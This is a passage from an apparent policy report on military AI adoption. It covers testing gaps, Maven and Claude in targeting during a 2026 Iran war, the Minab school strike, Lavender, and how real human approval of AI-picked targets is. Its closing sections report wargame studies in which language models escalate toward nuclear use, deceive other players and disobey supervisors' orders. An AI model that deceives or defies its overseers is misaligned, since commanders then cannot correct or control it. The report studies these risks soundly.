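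The PLA may also find it harder than the American military to test AI realistically, because it has not fought a major war since its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. Hegseth's strategy describes operational data from two decades of American combat and intelligence work as an advantage that no other military can match. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found experts who doubted the quality of the PLA's data and networks and its ability to test AI systems. These experts may have exaggerated the problems to attract funding, but their concerns are much like those of American specialists.

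Steckler cites reports that China trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking its data centres. American testers therefore need to know how a system performs against people trying to fool it, and they may learn little about that from ordinary trials.

Chinese policy on human control is about as flexible as American policy. At the United Nations, China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. Such a weapon must, all at once, be lethal, act with no human involvement at any point in its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that selects its own targets but has a working off switch would not meet this definition. China could support the ban and still build almost any weapon it is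 likely to want.

Trump's memorandum claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". There is too little public evidence to confirm this about China, and little is known about how the PLA tests what it buys. It could be fielding untested systems, or it could be having the same kind of procurement troubles as the Pentagon. As in any security dilemma, American officials who assume the worst have a reason to cut their own testing, and Chinese officials can read Hegseth's strategy and assume the worst about the United States.

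### Is it an arms race?

Hegseth refers to an "AI arms race" in his strategy, but many specialists avoid the term, which scholars usually reserve for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre argued against it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), citing an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI-related military research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget. He also considered AI a general-purpose technology, more like computers than battleships, so he saw much of its spread through the armed forces as ordinary modernisation.

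Spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 was the first with a separate line for autonomous systems. That line was $13.4 billion, about 1.3% of the roughly $1 trillion that Steckler gives for defence appropriations that year. Spending on autonomous systems is not strictly comparable with spending on AI, because some autonomous systems use little AI and much military AI controls no vehicle. The administration has requested $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027. Only part of that money is for AI, although a 50% rise in defence spending in one year would look like an arms race by most definitions.

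AI that takes up a small share of a military's budget can still influence a large share of its decisions. Adding a commercial language model to existing targeting software costs far less than building a destroyer, but it may affect many more strikes. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much real power a military has delegated to AI.

Scharre accepted that AI creates a security dilemma, and his main concern was that competition would push militaries into a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each cuts its testing to avoid falling behind. This could happen without unusual growth in spending, so someone who rejects the term "arms race" can still think early fielding is a serious danger.

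### Eight barriers to adoption

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Steckler makes the most detailed case that the American military adopts AI too slowly to outpace its testing. He served as an Army aviation officer and interviewed officials, engineers and people with experience of the war in Ukraine. He identifies eight barriers to adoption, using autonomous drones as his main example. He expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most, but not all, of them, and the last column of the table applies that judgement to each barrier.

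| Barrier | Example from Steckler's study | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Waymo's self-driving cars still need remote human helpers on streets they know | Research speeds up, but some problems remain |
| Culture | For years the Army paired helicopters with drones that some units left behind when they deployed | Resistance weakens |
| Bureaucracy | A programme to buy drones quickly had to use the services' existing contracts | Reviews become shorter |
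| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Agreement becomes easier |
| Industry | One manufacturer says building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much | Factories and parts remain scarce |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter flew a year after its contract but needed six more years of development and tests | Tests become much shorter |
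| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them | Training and reorganisation still take time |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Approval becomes faster, but commanders keep authority |

The helicopter case shows that an army can be stubborn as well as slow. In 2006 a task force in Iraq paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said that success rates rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later tried to make the pairing standard with an ageing drone, the Shadow, that could not keep up with the helicopters. Officers had few ways to report the problem and good reasons to praise the programme. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army therefore continued the programme until 2025. An organisation like this may reject a good AI system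 for years, then adopt a bad one and ignore the complaints.

Rushing a weapon's development can also delay it or make it unreliable. The United States ordered the THAAD missile defence system in 1992 and began testing it in 1995. After years of failures, its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first unit entered service in 2008. The military also rushed out the M-16 rifle in Vietnam, and it often failed marines in combat. Steckler wants the Pentagon to invest in better test environments, because soldiers will not use AI they do not trust.

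Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University raise similar doubts. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* treats integration, more than invention, as the real test of innovation. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* predicts that many current projects will never succeed and that soldiers will rarely use some of the systems they do receive. It also warns that over-eager soldiers may rely on systems that they do not fully understand and that cannot grasp context.

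### Data, judgment and trust

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, offers a more general reason for doubt. They describe AI as a tool for prediction, which they define as using available data to fill in missing information. Decisions also require judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. As prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, but both are hard to get in war because enemies hide and deceive, every war differs from the last, and commanders often disagree about their goals.

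Their argument helps predict where automation will work. If the data are good and the goal is clear, as in much routine administration, a machine can take over. If the data are good but the goal is unclear, people and machines have to share the work. If the data are poor and the goal is unclear, as in most questions of strategy, people should decide. The most worrying combination is a clear goal with poor data, which Goldfarb and Lindsay call "premature automation". An order to destroy enemy tanks is easy to state, so a commander may be tempted to leave it to a machine. But the machine may miss a tank under a net or attack an inflatable decoy. A camera that used AI to spot intruders once missed American marines who had disguised themselves as trees or crept along under cardboard boxes.

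Commanders often have their own reasons for holding back on AI. An officer who sends troops forward needs to know what the weapons around them will do, and may prefer a simple weapon to a more sophisticated one that sometimes behaves unexpectedly. A defence official told Steckler that the captain of an American warship delayed an AI-based software update during fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024 because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Ukraine has a far stronger motive to automate, but it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperformed the available autonomous systems.

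This caution protects much better against unreliable systems than against misaligned ones, which may perform well for months and earn a captain's trust. Officers also have less chance to refuse software that headquarters runs for the whole force.

### Office tools

Hegseth's strategy includes GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models at all classification levels. No one could test such general tools for every task so many people might give them. Given this and the 30-day target for new models, the military is almost certainly fielding office AI faster than it can test it thoroughly.

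For most office work this is probably a reasonable risk. If a chatbot summarizes a meeting badly, someone can correct the summary, and the office can return to its old methods within a day. Other office tasks have wider effects. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a trial in which AI will help manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). An error could expose a secret or keep a warning from the officer who needs it. New Pentagon procedures for writing software with AI also took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Faults in AI-written code could spread from an office into the systems that direct weapons.

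### Targeting software

Maven, the American decision-support system, shows the clearest signs of haste in a lethal role. The military has developed it since 2017, mostly with computer vision (software that finds objects in images). An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. After the military added Claude to streamline operators' work, the number rose to 5,000. American forces used Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

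So the older part of Maven had years of development before that campaign, while the language model was a recent addition. The language model is also harder to test. Testers can check a vision model against photographs whose contents they already know. They have no agreed correct answers for a model that summarizes evidence about thousands of possible targets, because two competent officers might disagree about which details matter. A trial that measured only the number of targets processed would have shown a fivefold improvement even if the quality of the evidence had fallen.

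The Pentagon has published little about how it evaluated the combined system, so this does not prove that it skipped necessary tests. But several of Steckler's barriers barely apply to targeting software. It needs no new factory, and a central headquarters can adopt it without retraining the whole force. The military can therefore field it much faster than drones, and has strong reasons to do so once a war starts.

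### Drones

The American record on drones mostly supports the sceptics. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. But the Switchblade had had too little initial testing, which left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine.

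More recent purchases have gone faster. In summer 2025 a small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, a Ukrainian drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable scored 99.3 out of 100 and won by more than ten points. Both drones succeeded more because of their simple designs and low prices than because of advanced autonomy. Steckler expects the United States to end up with many cheap, small drones that people control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

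Hegseth wants to speed this up with an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. Its purpose is to deal with a procurement system too slow for the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will also create its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Fully creating the command requires legislation, but if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate whatever authority he already has.

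The memo defines the command's mission by speed, scale and cost and does not mention testing. That may only mean testing is another office's job, but nobody will judge the new commander mainly by how many faulty drones were kept from the troops. The plans are also evidence that the Pentagon has been slow, since a military already fielding these weapons quickly would need fewer orders to speed up. Hegseth had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems in July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In November he reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

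### Command

Software that directs whole forces is the most powerful use of AI in war, and it is still mostly a plan. Agent Network, one of the seven leading projects in Hegseth's strategy, is meant to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to executing kill chains. Hegseth wanted all seven projects to hold a first demonstration by 9 July 2026. Even after a successful demonstration, they would have been far from regular use, since Replicator shows how much can go wrong between choosing a system and giving it to units that know how to use it.

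Militaries are not yet fielding formal AI command systems faster than they can test them. Steckler finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Informal reliance on AI is harder to measure. An officer who asks a chatbot how to deploy a battalion may be using AI for command even though the Pentagon bought the chatbot as an office tool, and nobody will have tested it for that purpose.

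### Slow on average, hasty in places

An armed force can be slow to adopt AI overall and still take large risks with a few systems. Suppose a military fields 100 AI systems in a year. It tests 97 of them thoroughly, so that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident, and rushes the other three, each of which has a 5% chance. The three rushed systems would account for about 60% of the expected accidents, but they would barely change the average time from contract to service, so a study of that average would probably miss them.

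Militaries probably rush some kinds of AI more than others. Leaders hurry the systems they think they need most in a war, and software can be fielded fastest. A targeting model that runs at headquarters is both urgent and easy to install, so it may be in use long before an autonomous drone that requires new factories, batteries and training. The sceptics' evidence that drones are slow to field is sound, but it doesn't show that software will be equally slow.

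War would make the difference larger. Of Steckler's eight barriers, those that war would lower most include the reviews, testing and approval to fire that catch mistakes. Shortages of parts, factories and trained units would last much longer. A country at war might therefore field fewer AI systems than its leaders wanted and test each one less than it would in peacetime.

Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which could weaken the same checks before a war begins. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve new unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, but its soldiers then use the systems in combat and quickly find out what fails. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it", one of them told Steckler. An American unit that shortened its tests the same way in peacetime would get no such feedback and might not discover a fault until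 its first battle.

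## Does a person who approves each strike still control the outcome?

Armed forces can field targeting software within weeks, and commanders often defend its use by saying that an officer still approves every strike. The officer has real control only if they can recognise a bad target, have time to look for one, and are free to say no. Otherwise, the software in effect chooses the target and the officer's approval is a formality. The difference is hard to tell from outside, because an officer who approves 990 targets out of 1,000 may have an excellent list or may barely be reading it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough.

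### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In its part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, with the help of the Maven Smart System. The average was about 342 targets a day, far below both the first day's total and the 5,000 a day that Maven can reportedly process.

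Maven puts intelligence from many sources (179 at Central Command in 2024) on a single map, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images. An operator can select a target, compare the time, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike, and watch its effects on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March that people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but each transfer may have given someone a chance to notice a mistake.

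Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude did within Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still led the targeting. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon reportedly used AI even to assess whether strikes were legal. These accounts may all be partly right. If a model selects which few of several hundred reports an analyst reads, it can influence the target list without nominating any targets.

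The Pentagon maintains that Maven does not select or remove targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. That describes formal authority. Judging who had control in practice requires knowing how often commanders rejected or reordered the system's suggestions. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the campaign for its article *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

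AI can also mislead commanders before anyone has proposed a target. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, but the report was false, and the people who wrote it had used AI. Summarising intelligence is the lowest level of delegated power, yet in this case it could have contributed to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

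### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, as described by Air Force Times.

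An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times, as cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military's databases also contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets.

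There is good evidence that the American military relied on outdated information, that one of its analysts had recorded the change, and that commanders had reason to doubt their data. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible. United Nations investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

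AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. They think the base was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. O'Connor, writing eight months later, cites media reports that also blame over-reliance on AI. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings. Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether Maven ranked the school, whether Claude summarised any document about it, or how long the approving officer spent on it.

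AI may have contributed even if it never processed the school's entry. Commanders who can strike 1,000 targets in a day need that many to strike, so they have a reason to accept old entries they might otherwise have set aside. This is only a plausible guess. Cohen's sources linked the bypassed warnings to the rush for targets, but they did not link the rush to Maven.

The strike also shows the limits of human approval. People had reviewed the building repeatedly, and another officer looking at the same database would have had little reason to object. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only with separate information, such as a recent photograph or the school's website. The US military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether commanders used it before this strike.

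The military also did not make full use of what it could have learned afterwards. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although its forces were still attacking Iran. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the usual review. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If Central Command kept the lessons from officers who were still choosing targets, those officers could not correct the process that had produced the mistake, even though they could approve each strike.

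### What it costs to check a target

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds on average, and 5,000 is one every 17. Each review can take longer than that, because many people can review targets in parallel. The number of reviewers who must be on duty at any moment is the targets per day times the minutes spent on each, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day.

| Targets per day | Average interval | Reviewers on duty, 20-second check | 10-minute check | 1-hour check |
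|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average for the 38 days) | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 seconds | 1 | 7 | 42 |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 17 seconds | 2 | 35 | 209 |

Checking each of 5,000 targets for ten minutes takes about 833 staff-hours, which three eight-hour shifts of 35 people could cover in a day. Maven has roughly 80,000 users, judging by CSIS's figures, so the Pentagon could surely find those 105 reviewers. Careful review is therefore possible at the software's speed, but the Pentagon would have to assign the staff.

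Reviewers with the right skills are hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that he could already barely find people for it in 2017. Review also delays each strike, which matters if the target is a missile launcher about to drive away but not if it is a building.

Saving staff is one of Maven's main attractions. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 to the Iran war as well, though the clearest evidence for it comes from those exercises. If 20 people each worked 12 hours to process 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes for all the work on each target, including finding it and choosing a weapon. With 5,000 targets, they would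 have less than three. A cell of 100 people would still be 95% smaller than the 2003 cell, and it could spend 72 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets.

The Pentagon has recently cut staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. In 2022 it began a programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, has cut its own civilian-harm team from ten people to one. One person working 12 hours a day for the 38 days could have spent about two minutes on each target, and a team of ten could have spent about 21. Such teams do not clear every target, so others may still have reviewed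 the strikes. But the cuts suggest that the Pentagon did not use the staff time saved by software to check more carefully for civilians.

The Iran campaign gives only limited support to the argument, which commanders will make, that any delay helps the enemy. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". According to Axios, Cooper had reported by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. If careful checks had slowed the strikes on fixed sites by a few days, the United States would probably still have reached the end of the list by midsummer. The case for haste is stronger in the first hours, when surprise lets an attacker destroy launchers and aircraft before they disperse, but it does not apply to strikes on buildings such as schools and offices,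 which cannot move.

### Israeli systems in Gaza

Israel used AI to propose targets on a large scale before the United States did. Its Habsora ("the Gospel") system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system marks people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that one such system could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before it existed.

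The most detailed account of Lavender comes from journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and concluded that the system was right about 90% of the time. After that, officers could treat its output almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home.

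If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. Checking every name takes about 206 staff-hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 at ten minutes each. Thirty-five people working around the clock could finish the longer check in just over a week. In ten minutes, a reviewer might not be able to establish whether someone belonged to an armed group, but could check more than his sex.

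The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack complied with international law and Israeli rules.

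Part of the disagreement is about words, because software that cross-references sources and gives people a score could fit both descriptions. The accounts of review are harder to reconcile. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but there were six of them and they described their own work, while the military described what its rules require. The two accounts could both be true, since an army's rules can require an independent examination even if its officers spend only 20 seconds on it.

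Even by Abraham's account, senior commanders still controlled the campaign. They chose to use the system, accepted its error rate and decided how many civilians a strike could kill. But the officers who approved individual strikes had given up most of their control over who died. A commander may accept this when the people wrongly targeted are the other side's civilians. If the system had marked one in ten of the army's own soldiers as enemies, the army would have withdrawn it at once.

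### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Trust in automation has also killed allied airmen. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) mentions two cases from 2003, neither involving modern AI, in which American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

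A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 ten days later. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared on the battery's screen, and its crew received an order to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although no one had ordered it to fire.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and reported that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board calculated that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, a system that made only one error in a million could still kill someone.

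The Patriot cases differ from Minab and Gaza in two ways. The crews had only seconds or minutes to decide, so more reviewers would not have given them more time. The army also soon knew exactly what had gone wrong, because the victims were identifiable allies who had radios and whose governments demanded answers. Mistaken strikes in enemy territory are much easier to miss, so false confidence in a targeting system can last longer.

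### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer and could change it after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group.

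People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the researchers' description of the AI also affected trust. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more prone to automation bias, and only deeper training would help. But the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, not officers who would have to face the consequences of a mistake.

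In another experiment published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel more real. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided whether to fire on one of them from a simulated drone. A robot then gave an opinion that the researchers had chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision 58% of the time in one version of the experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The images appeared so briefly that participants had good reason to doubt their memory, which makes the experiment a fair test of approval under time pressure but not of approval in general.

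In a 2025 exercise called DASH-3, the US Air Force had AI software and crews who do this work each plan responses to battle problems. The crews took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The best software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its plans were viable. These are the Air Force's own figures. After an earlier round, an Air Force general said that the software was faster but that its plans were not always workable.

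Results like these make automation bias harder to prevent. An officer who approves every plan from software that is right 97% of the time will do better than crews that are right 48% of the time, so deferring to the software is sensible on average. But about 30 of every 1,000 plans would be bad, and an officer who has just approved 30 good plans in a row will expect another and may not notice if the next one is wrong. DASH-3 measured the quality of the software's plans, but human control depends more on how many of the bad ones officers would catch. Militaries could measure this by adding known bad targets to the queue during training and counting how many the reviewers reject.

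A language model may make the problem worse because it gives reasons for its recommendations. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and a ranked list encourage excessive deference. Precise coordinates do not show that the target is military rather than, for example, a school.

### Using machines to catch human mistakes

People made terrible targeting errors long before AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the overwhelmed crew believed it was descending to attack. The Patriot crews of 2003 erred by trusting a system that was wrong, but the *Vincennes* crew would not have shot down the airliner if they had relied more on theirs.

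Minab may be a similar case. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error, since a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. Software could run such a search on all 13,000 targets in a few hours, which no team of analysts could do. It could also send doubtful targets to a person before the commander sees the list. This would give reviewers the independent information they lacked in February.

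Central Command has since adopted part of this idea. Together with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to Maven so that the system can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. It is also not yet clear how well the changes work, because the Pentagon has not released error rates from before and after them. According to Lewis, militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not build them.

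The evidence that AI protects a force's own people is better. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credited it with cutting the time needed to get threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Stanley told a conference in May that he wanted people and machines to catch each other's mistakes, and that this would "drastically reduce the errors". That is a reasonable aim, but it works only if the person has the time and information to disagree with the machine.

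A lower error rate may not mean fewer deaths. Suppose a force without AI strikes 100 targets a day and two of them are mistakes, an error rate of 2%. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but lets the force strike 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten mistakes a day. The error rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep the number at two. If the list of targets is fixed and AI only helps the force get through it sooner, halving the error rate halves the total number of mistakes. The effect on civilians therefore depends on whether commanders use the software to check the targets they already have or to find more.

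## How do today's AI models behave when given military decisions?

If officers tend to approve what a machine recommends, its recommendations matter a lot. Outsiders cannot watch a language model advise commanders in a real war, so researchers have put models in charge of simulated countries. These games give some idea of how readily models escalate conflicts. They show less about misalignment, and most of the evidence on that comes from civilian tests and accidents.

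### Early wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, created eight imaginary countries and put the same language model in charge of all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day, each country could take up to three actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and send messages to the others. A second model described the consequences. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real effects and did not mention the simulation. They tested five models in three settings (a calm world, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

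All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In some games, the researchers' escalation score for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rose by more than half in a single day, and they found no pattern that predicted these jumps. Every model also built up its armed forces, although disarmament would have brought benefits such as greater political stability.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm setting, nuclear attacks made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, but each game contained so many actions that this averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell that version as an adviser, but the comparison suggests that safety training makes a large difference, which is a reason to worry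 about anyone who removes it.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or just for the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences that the researchers gave the imaginary players, which is a serious weakness if a headquarters wants to use a model to guess how a particular enemy general would act.

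Models are not always more aggressive than people. In December 2023, a human team and an AI system separately played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan, while people played China. The humans kept escalating and the AI played defensively, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). This was a single exercise, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic crises are still rare.

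Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. In simulations, these models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being instructed to, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. This disobedience matters more than aggression for the risk of losing control, because a commander can overrule an aggressive model only if it follows orders.

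### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, wanted to see how models behave in longer crises, where they can build a reputation and exploit it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in pairs, as leaders of two nuclear-armed countries. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

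The two countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to the fear of an imminent nuclear attack.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each option but not its score. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

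The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. All-out war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a crisis over a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated its less extreme choice.

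*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies the 95% figure to nuclear threats, while Payne also applies it to tactical nuclear use. His scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a game could count towards the 95% without any nuclear explosion. He mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. Even allowing for this, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

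Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest move the models made was to return their forces to where they had started, which accounted for about 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### Deception and deadlines

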